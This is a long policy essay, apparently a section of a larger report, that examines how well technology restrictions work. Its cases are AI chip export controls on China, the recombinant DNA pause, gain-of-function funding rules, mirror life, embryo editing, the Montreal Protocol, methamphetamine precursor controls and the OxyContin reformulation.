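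China's own chips have become good but remain scarce. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the H200 only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C, the best chip from China's Huawei. The 910C is therefore far above the American limit of 4,800, and the control can now limit only how many chips of that quality China has. The same study cites an estimate that the production capacity of companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would be 2.2% in 2027. The share could fall that much even if Huawei doubled its output, if Nvidia's grew nearly fivefold.

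Some of the early Chinese supply used processor dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through front companies. Anyone who counted the finished chips as domestic output would have overestimated what Chinese factories could do.

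Smuggling estimates are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would equal that of more than 900,000 H20s. So a fairly small number of smuggled chips can undo much of the effect of limiting the performance of chips sold legally.

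A more recent analysis found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. This is stronger evidence than a rumour, but it doesn't show that anyone smuggled the chips, because the developers could have rented them abroad.

The quality of Chinese models is easier to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That gap is small compared with the difference in computing power. A chip limit doesn't affect Chinese developers' ability to learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models. The gap between the best models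 is also a poor measure of how many people each country's companies can serve or how many experiments their researchers can run, and a chip shortage would probably affect those first.

### Did the controls buy time?

Chinese technology executives say that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When BIS restricted renting in November 2026, Tencent's president said that the rule "sets everyone back in China." Chinese companies also reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. They would be unlikely to have done so if they could get enough chips of similar quality at home.

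The controls on manufacturing equipment make this shortage hard for China to overcome. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so its factories have to make advanced chips with slower methods that produce more defective ones. The limits of the 1990s had no similar controls behind them, because companies in many countries could make encryption software or fast computers. If the production estimates are right, China was still falling further behind in the quantity of chips in 2026.

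Supporters can also accept that the limits don't stop everything. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the first rule, so its success is partly due to a badly chosen measure. Better algorithms let developers do more with each chip, but they help everyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that those with more computing power are therefore likely to stay ahead, and can use their lead to build defences.

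But the danger that BIS described in 2022 was military, and a lead of some months in commercial models does not necessarily mean that China's military is weaker. There is little public evidence about whether any Chinese weapons programme has had to wait for chips.

### Did they speed up China's own industry?

Before 2022 Chinese technology companies had little reason to buy domestic AI chips, because Nvidia's were better and came with familiar software. The export controls gave them a reason. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. James reports that domestic chips had taken over the market by August 2026. Huawei and its rivals now have customers who must use their chips, report faults and write software for them.

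China's refusal of the H200 is the best evidence for this view. A government desperate for computing power would have taken 600,000 good chips already in Hong Kong. China seems to have decided that protecting the market for its own manufacturers mattered more, and it may have concluded from the reversals of 2025 that it could not depend on American supplies. Bessent attributed the small number of orders to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably "many years behind."

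This argument has some historical support. Britain once banned exports of textile machinery, but according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ban completely failed to stop the machines from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. They expect the gap in AI chips to be temporary too.

However, China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The controls also made Chinese chips more profitable, but they made the equipment to produce them harder to get.

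### What would settle the question

The two views can both be right for different periods. The controls may have reduced China's computing power in the 2020s while helping its manufacturers become serious competitors in the 2030s. The views also lead to different predictions, some of which outsiders could test.

The most useful figure would be the total processing power of the chips that Chinese factories produce each year. If it grows faster than Nvidia's output, China is succeeding in replacing restricted chips with its own, but if it continues to fall behind, the controls are still delaying China's progress. Since the Chinese government supported both AI chips and simpler chips that the United States did not restrict, comparing the two would help show how much of the growth in AI chips was a response to the controls.

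A shrinking black-market premium for Nvidia chips during strict enforcement would also suggest that Huawei had caught up, because smugglers can charge a large premium only while buyers consider domestic chips a poor substitute. The rule on renting provides another test. If Chinese companies relied heavily on foreign data centres, their new models should fall further behind in 2027, unless they find other ways to use the same chips.

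None of these measurements would show whether the Chinese armed forces had become less dangerous. To find that out, researchers would need to know which chips military projects use and whether shortages have delayed those projects. Procurement notices and captured equipment might reveal some of this, but most of the evidence is probably secret.

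## Can scientists give up one line of research and keep the rest?

Export limits apply to measurable products, but a ban on a line of research has to apply earlier, when even the researchers may not know what an experiment will produce. Biologists have the most experience with such bans, beginning with a pause they imposed on themselves in 1974.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off.

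In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside cells. They asked only for caution about splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and the rest of molecular biology carried on.

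The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method. Only a few laboratories had the skill to do the deferred experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all kept to the pause.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should come next. In the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg and four others recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, still wait. The precautions were of two kinds. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, for example because they needed nutrients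 that only the laboratory supplied. The Foresight Institute later proposed the same safeguard for nanomachines.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic medical research, modeled its 1976 guidelines on Asilomar. The guidelines graded experiments partly by where the DNA came from. DNA from a close relative of humans seemed more likely to carry a virus that could infect people, so experiments with monkey DNA required a more secure laboratory than experiments with frog DNA.

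### Was the danger real?

NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the weakened bacterium most laboratories used was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA it carried. Government scientists had also done one of the feared experiments in a high-security laboratory. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria almost never infected mice.

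No one is known to have fallen ill from the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter deferred. This is more likely because the danger was small to begin with than because of the precautions, since scientists went on to do huge amounts of such work with much weaker precautions and it stayed safe. If so, s in the accounting rule was close to zero, and even perfect compliance could not have removed much harm. James Watson, who signed the letter, came to regret it for this reason.

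Nobody knew this in 1974, though, and the pause lasted only seven months. The guidelines that followed probably hindered research more, because they pushed some work into scarce high-security laboratories and encouraged people to find ways round the rules. When the company Genentech set out to make human insulin in bacteria, it built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, partly because the rules for synthetic DNA were easier to meet. As in the dispute over toxins, the rules treated a substance differently depending on how it was made.

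The guidelines also defined the hazard by a technique, gene splicing, which turned out to be a poor guide to which laboratories were dangerous. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research." According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, the current guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and similar molecules, while the new policy would also cover natural germs that cause human disease.

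### Making pathogens worse on purpose

In 2011 two teams of virologists, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported making forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, and which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics said the teams had made a super flu (WFDD, 2023). Advisers to the US government first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), this "halfway option" proved unworkable, and the papers came out in full in 2012.

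*Gain-of-function research* is a loose term for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of these experiments are harmless, and the US government has tried five times to define the dangerous ones.

| Year | Measure | Work singled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pause in federal funding | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air |
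| 2017 | Special review before funding | Enhancing a pathogen that is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent |
| 2024 | Wider review | Enhancing a pathogen that could spread widely and cause at least moderate disease, and risky work on a longer list of agents |
| 2025 | Executive order suspending funding | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research on any pathogen |
| 2026 | Ban on federal funding | Research with any of seven outcomes, if it could seriously harm society |

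The 2014 pause was too broad. It stopped 21 projects, and over the next three years NIH let ten of them continue. Several of the ten concerned MERS, a coronavirus that was killing people in the Middle East. To test treatments, researchers needed a version that could infect mice, and making one meant altering the virus in a way the pause prohibited.

The 2017 rules probably covered too little research. By January 2023 officials had sent only three proposed lines of research to the special review, all on influenza. The government's biosecurity advisers, NSABB (2023), warned that requiring a pathogen to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could make reviewers overlook work that might cause a pandemic. Covid-19 kills a small share of those it infects but spreads so easily that it devastated the world (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022), so someone could have argued that a virus just like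 the one that causes it fell outside the definition.

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the next attempt as broader than the existing rules but narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. People on both sides cautiously welcomed it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended funding in the meantime.

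### Tuberculosis and the 2025 suspensions

In response to the order, NIH asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The staff made the list but then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

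The result was more than 40 suspended awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is an odd target because few experts expect an altered strain to cause a sudden pandemic. The disease kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the suspended projects used no pathogens and studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses, according to Huxiu, a Chinese site that carried a translation of a report in Science.

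These mistakes resulted from NIH's choice to stop anything that might be dangerous and sort the projects out later, which would have been reasonable if the sorting had been quick. But Reason (2025) reported that September that the order's deadlines for a new policy had passed, while there were signs that NIH was still funding other risky work on viruses. In July 2026, more than a year after the first suspensions, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the flagged projects would stay paused until it had worked out how to apply the new rules.

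### Seven forbidden outcomes

The policy dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for research that would do any of seven things to a biological agent or its hosts. These include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or immunity, changing which species or tissues it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban on recreating extinct pathogens covers the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Kurzweil and Joy had wanted to keep out of print. The genome has been public since 2005, and a funding ban can do little about its availability.

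Taken literally, the list covers much ordinary medical research, including adapting a human virus to mice. A second condition is meant to narrow it to work that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak. The policy then sorts research by how likely these results are.

- If there is a "substantial risk" of a forbidden outcome, the government may not fund the work.
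- If experts would give the outcome a "non-trivial likelihood", an independent board must first confirm that the project does not fall under the ban.
- If the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely, the policy leaves the work alone.

No numbers separate "substantial" from "non-trivial", so two careful reviewers could easily put the same project in different categories. Scientists have to predict the result before applying, but Gronvall objected that people often do experiments because they cannot predict the result. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Scientists who misjudge a project's category can lose federal money for up to five years, so they have a good reason to avoid borderline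 projects.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones look at what the research could lead to. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, welcomes the case-by-case review because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will try. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a list with a general rule, but the 2026 policy has only a general rule, and the agencies have to supply the detail. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either November 2026 or January 2027.

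### Research that nobody in government pays for

All these measures work mainly through grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no general federal law on laboratory biosafety carries legal penalties. The main exception covers the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the Covid-19 virus, and NIH officials said they had learned of the work from the press. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not have to ask NIH first.

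The 2026 policy partly closes that gap. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences must now look for dangerous work on its premises, whoever pays for it, and report it each year. An organisation that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would need a new law. The policy doesn't cover purely computational research unless a foreign entity "of concern" is involved, nor does it cover work done abroad with foreign money.

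It is very hard to tell whether any of this has made a pandemic less likely. Only a handful of laboratories have done the most alarming experiments, and an accident would be unlikely in any given year, so a decade without an accident proves little. Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from animals or from a laboratory. The drawbacks are easier to see. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests. The complaint came from people whose grants were at stake, but the tuberculosis projects suggest it has some merit. If a single experiment could start a pandemic, a rule should be judged mainly by whether it stops that experiment. Suspending 40 projects of mostly modest risk is poor evidence that it would.

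### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make the reversed forms of some of these molecules. A *mirror organism*, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of such reversed molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes their reasoning, which they supported with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might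 be unable to attack it, and existing antibiotics might not work. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one could still survive and spread. They estimated that nobody would be able to make one for at least ten years.

The warning is more persuasive because several of the group had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks, according to Patrika, an Indian newspaper. The group asked scientists to stop trying to make mirror organisms, and funders to announce that they would not fund such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these molecules down slowly and they could be used in long-lasting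 drugs.

The same chemistry leads to both mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and mirror bacteria, which could, so research on the two is hard to separate. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in cells, could produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Stopping early would mean losing useful drugs, while stopping just before the last step would leave little for anyone who ignored the ban to do. *Mirror life research trajectories*, a project description from the research organisation RAND, acknowledges that there is no established way to decide which work to restrict and which only to monitor. Some scientists also think any ban is premature while mirror organisms are still so far from being made.

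The usual advice for an uncertain technology is to proceed carefully and adjust, as biologists did after Asilomar. That worked because they could test the feared bacteria in a sealed laboratory, where the bacteria proved feeble. A RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that this approach would not work for mirror life, because the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Researchers can still check parts of the argument safely, such as by measuring how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules. But they cannot fully test it without making the organism, so regulators may never have the kind of evidence for easing the ban that let NIH relax its rules on recombinant DNA.

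On 31 July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. That was almost true, but three days earlier the United States had released a policy on high-risk research, with a footnote that bars federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms". The footnote doesn't specify at what point research leading towards such an organism should stop. A project to build a component might go to the review board if experts saw a non-trivial chance that it would lead to an organism. Private laboratories and other countries could ignore the policy, so RAND's strategy puts talks with China first.

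Mirror life is easier to give up than most candidates for a ban. No company sells it, no army depends on it and few careers are built on it, so stopping now would require almost no sacrifice. That will probably change if laboratories get closer to creating it.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Doctors can edit the genes in a patient's blood cells without affecting the patient's children. If they edit an early embryo, the change will usually be in every cell of the person who develops from it, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it. This is called *heritable genome editing*. A mistake could harm people who never agreed to the treatment, and critics also fear that parents would use embryo editing to choose traits such as height or intelligence.

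CRISPR, a tool that made gene editing much cheaper and easier, arrived in 2012. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions had been answered and society broadly agreed. They supported laboratory research on embryos that nobody would implant. Many countries already prohibited heritable editing. The US Congress blocked it indirectly, with a clause in the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to try it.

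He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical case was weak because there were already reliable ways to stop the girls' father, who had HIV, from passing it on. His data suggested that the edits did not match the protective variant found in nature and were missing from some of the girls' cells. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year.

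Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's work, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China, which had only had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, made the practice a crime in 2021. The World Health Organization called such editing irresponsible, and prominent researchers demanded a worldwide moratorium. No other birth from an edited embryo has been confirmed since.

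The norm did not produce the whistle-blowing that Joy had wanted. Several American researchers knew something of He's plans, but none made them public. The rest of the world found out only because He wanted credit. Someone who wanted secrecy could have edited embryos in an ordinary fertility clinic without the pregnancy or the child looking unusual, so the count of three children is a minimum.

### Companies that stop one step short

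By 2025 three American start-ups were interested in editing embryos for use in pregnancy: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive raised about $30 million from private investors, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 conference in Berkeley where some participants wanted to go beyond preventing disease and engineer smarter and stronger children. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict", and she started another company, Origin Genomics.

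On a visit, NPR found that Origin Genomics keeps embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases and tests its editing tools on stem cells from them (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Tie argues that editing could spare future generations from diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. At its launch, the company said that it was "solely focused on research" and would follow federal and state rules. No one has shown that it has done otherwise. The American restriction applies to starting a pregnancy, so a private company can lawfully develop everything needed for that step.

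Critics reply that most couples at risk can already avoid passing on a disease by testing several embryos and implanting a healthy one. A small group cannot, such as couples in which both partners have the same recessive disease. Their need is real, but they are a small market for a company with $30 million to repay, which is one reason to doubt that the technology would be used only to prevent disease.

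The present restraint depends heavily on editing not yet being safe enough, which nearly everyone can agree on, whatever they think about designing children. If the companies make it safe, that argument will disappear. The remaining objections concern inequality and what parents may choose for their children, and people disagree much more about those. The American restriction would also be easy to remove, since Congress has to renew it every year.

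## What happens when users can switch to a substitute?

Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can test their embryos instead of editing them, so they lose little from a ban on editing. In other cases, whether a ban reduces the danger at all depends on the substitute. Researchers have measured how users switch to substitutes unusually well for three restrictions: the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, American controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine, and the redesign of the painkiller OxyContin.

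### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that don't burn. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

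The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, initially listed five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, while poorer countries with low use got ten more years. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, but the protocol lets members tighten the limits on any listed chemical. If members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the new limit binds even the countries that voted against it. Adding a chemical to the list is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

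Members soon used both procedures. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

Two other provisions gave countries economic reasons to join. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country outside the treaty would have lost its suppliers and export markets. Since 1991, richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that covers the extra cost of converting factories in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

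Production of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%. The treaty still allows companies to use some of them as raw material for other products, and for years it exempted asthma inhalers. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if countries keep their current policies.

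To estimate what would have happened without the ban, the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues modelled production of ozone-depleting chemicals growing by 3% a year. In their 2009 results, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The growth rate is an assumption, and governments would surely have reacted before losing that much ozone. But sales were rising in the 1980s, and nobody had a commercial reason to abandon a product that worked so well. The fall in use that the ban caused, c, must therefore be close to 1.

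The substitutes brought back little of the danger. Some companies switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which break down sooner than CFCs. Kilogram for kilogram, the most common HCFC destroys about 5.5% as much ozone as the main CFCs. If it had replaced every kilogram of CFC, r in the accounting rule would have been 0.055. Other companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and hardly affect ozone. Many needed neither, because a pump can work a spray bottle and soapy water can clean a circuit board.

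The chemical companies could sell some of these replacements themselves. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop. A worldwide ban was easier for such a company to accept than a national one, because foreign rivals could not undercut its new products by selling CFCs.

### Illegal CFCs in the air

One of the listed gases, CFC-11, was widely used to make insulating foam. By 2010 members were reporting almost no production of it, so its concentration in the air should have been falling faster each year. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that the decline had instead slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that an extra 13,000 tonnes was entering the air each year, most likely from new production.

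Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that roughly half of the increase in CFC-11 emissions, and possibly more, came from eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, questioned Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies told it that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, an HCFC. The treaty was also making HCFCs scarcer, so some of the illegal demand came from users switching from a restricted substitute back to the banned chemical.

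Chinese authorities raided factories and tightened inspections. By 2019, worldwide emissions had fallen to about their pre-2012 level, and scientists expected the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

Outsiders could detect this violation without entering a factory because the banned gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. A hidden germ laboratory produces no similar signal. But the cheating still went on for about six years before anyone published evidence, and there were too few monitoring stations near other industrial regions to locate the rest of the emissions.

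### The replacement gases and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs replaced CFCs without depleting the ozone layer, but they contributed to global warming. The most common HFC traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. CFCs trap even more, so replacing them slowed warming at first. But HFC emissions were growing as demand for refrigerators and air conditioners rose quickly.

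In 2009, small island states that feared rising seas proposed adding HFCs to the treaty. Members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 members have ratified it. Most rich countries must cut their HFC use by 85% by 2036. Most poorer ones had to stop increasing theirs in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. Scientists estimate that full compliance would avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100.

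HFCs barely affect ozone, so members were using an ozone treaty to limit a danger it had not been written to address. They could do this because the treaty already had the right meetings, experts and fund, and because the same few companies made most of the gases. Members still took seven years to agree on the change, and the slowest timetable runs until 2047.

### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

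Makers of methamphetamine, an addictive illegal stimulant, have long relied on ingredients that also have lawful uses in medicine, so the US government has tried to reduce the supply of the drug by controlling those ingredients. In 1995 it ended a record-keeping exemption for some distributors. That May, the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that appear to have been providing more than half of the ingredients illegal producers were using.

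Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the shutdown as a natural experiment. Most drug enforcement is continuous, so researchers can't easily tell whether it affects a drug market or responds to it. Here the supply fell suddenly, on a known date and for a known reason. Dobkin and Nicosia tracked methamphetamine's price and purity, hospital and treatment records, arrests, and drug tests of arrestees in California. They compared methamphetamine with other drugs, which a general change in policing or medical care should also have affected.

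| Measure | Largest change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

The share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine also fell by 55%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

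Users seem to have switched little. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review that includes the 1995 episode, reports that hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana did not change, although those for alcohol rose slightly. Arrests for marijuana also rose. Producers did most of the switching, by finding other sources of supply. The original drug then came back, and its users resumed buying it.

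The operation therefore helped, but only briefly. If the fall in hospital admissions had faded evenly from 50% to nothing over 18 months, the operation would have prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. That is a good result from closing two companies if the aim is a temporary reduction.

### Fewer laboratories, more imports

Between 2004 and 2006, most American states restricted shop sales of medicines containing ingredients used to make methamphetamine, in order to curb small home laboratories. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states that acted at different times and estimated that the rules reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. That helped the neighbours, since such laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste, but they detected no change in how much methamphetamine people used.

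Imports from Mexico probably explain much of the difference. According to Giommoni and colleagues, a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr found that the rules at least doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States. Mexican producers did not face that increase, and their share of the market rose from around 60% to 75–85% near the border and from 40% to 60–75% farthest from it. Prices still rose, by 30–35% near the border and 40–55% farthest from it, but the imports offset 62–83% of the increase that the rules would otherwise have caused. If the purpose of the rules was to make the drug expensive, that percentage is a direct estimate of r.

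The two studies disagree about whether prices rose. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found no increase. Both studies found that the laws greatly reduced domestic production but had much less effect on the market as a whole.

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies of 37 controls on chemicals used to make methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin, and classed 14 of the controls as effective. The benefits lasted from a few months to about seven years. Controls failed when they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, when they targeted small laboratories, or when suppliers found new sources and routes.

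The most durable success was a 2006 American rule on a chemical used in making cocaine. Cocaine prices doubled, the share of people who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32%, and neither had clearly returned to its earlier level when the studies ended five to eight years later. Producers had only recently adopted the chemical to replace one that was already controlled, so the rule closed off a known substitute. But Colombia and Mexico were also fighting the cocaine trade hard in those years, which makes the rule's own effect hard to isolate. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from one research team, led by James Cunningham. Critics have noted inconsistencies in its work, such as similar rules that appear to have had very different effects.

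Producers have continued to adapt. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, a summary from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), reports that methamphetamine seizures worldwide tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the amount of ingredients seized fell by 85%. It attributes the contrast partly to producers using larger laboratories and moving to countries with weaker controls, and partly to changes in how governments report their figures.

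### A pill that was harder to abuse

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, in 1996. Each pill holds a large dose and releases it over 12 hours, but people discovered that crushing the pill released the whole dose at once. It became one of the most widely abused medicines in the United States. In 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that was difficult to crush or dissolve, and stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies that August. Patients could still take the pill as prescribed.

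Purdue's reformulation of OxyContin looks like an ideal case of partial relinquishment, because it removed a single dangerous feature and kept the medical benefit. Purdue was the only lawful producer, so nobody could get around the change by making the old version. Reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

Deaths from heroin, an illegal opioid with similar effects, then rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, after changing little for a decade. The timing alone doesn't prove that the new OxyContin pill caused the rise, because governments were also closing corrupt pain clinics and monitoring prescriptions more closely. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin each year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in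 Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states where misuse had been more common.

Users switched to heroin after OxyContin was reformulated in 2010 to make it harder to abuse. Before then, a state's heroin deaths had been almost unrelated to its rate of OxyContin misuse, in both level and trend. The two began to move together in the year after the reformulation, and the relationship grew stronger until the data ended in 2013. For each additional percentage point of misuse a state had before 2010, misuse fell by an extra 0.8 points and annual heroin deaths rose by an extra 2.5 per 100,000. This works out to about 3.1 heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse that the reformulation removed.

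Alpert and colleagues checked several other explanations. The result held when they left out Florida, where the authorities had closed many clinics, and when they allowed for differences in state drug laws. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, which suggests that OxyContin itself was responsible. Heroin prices had not fallen further in the states with more OxyContin misuse, so cheaper heroin cannot explain the result. But a surge of new customers might have been expected to raise prices in those states, so supply was probably growing too.

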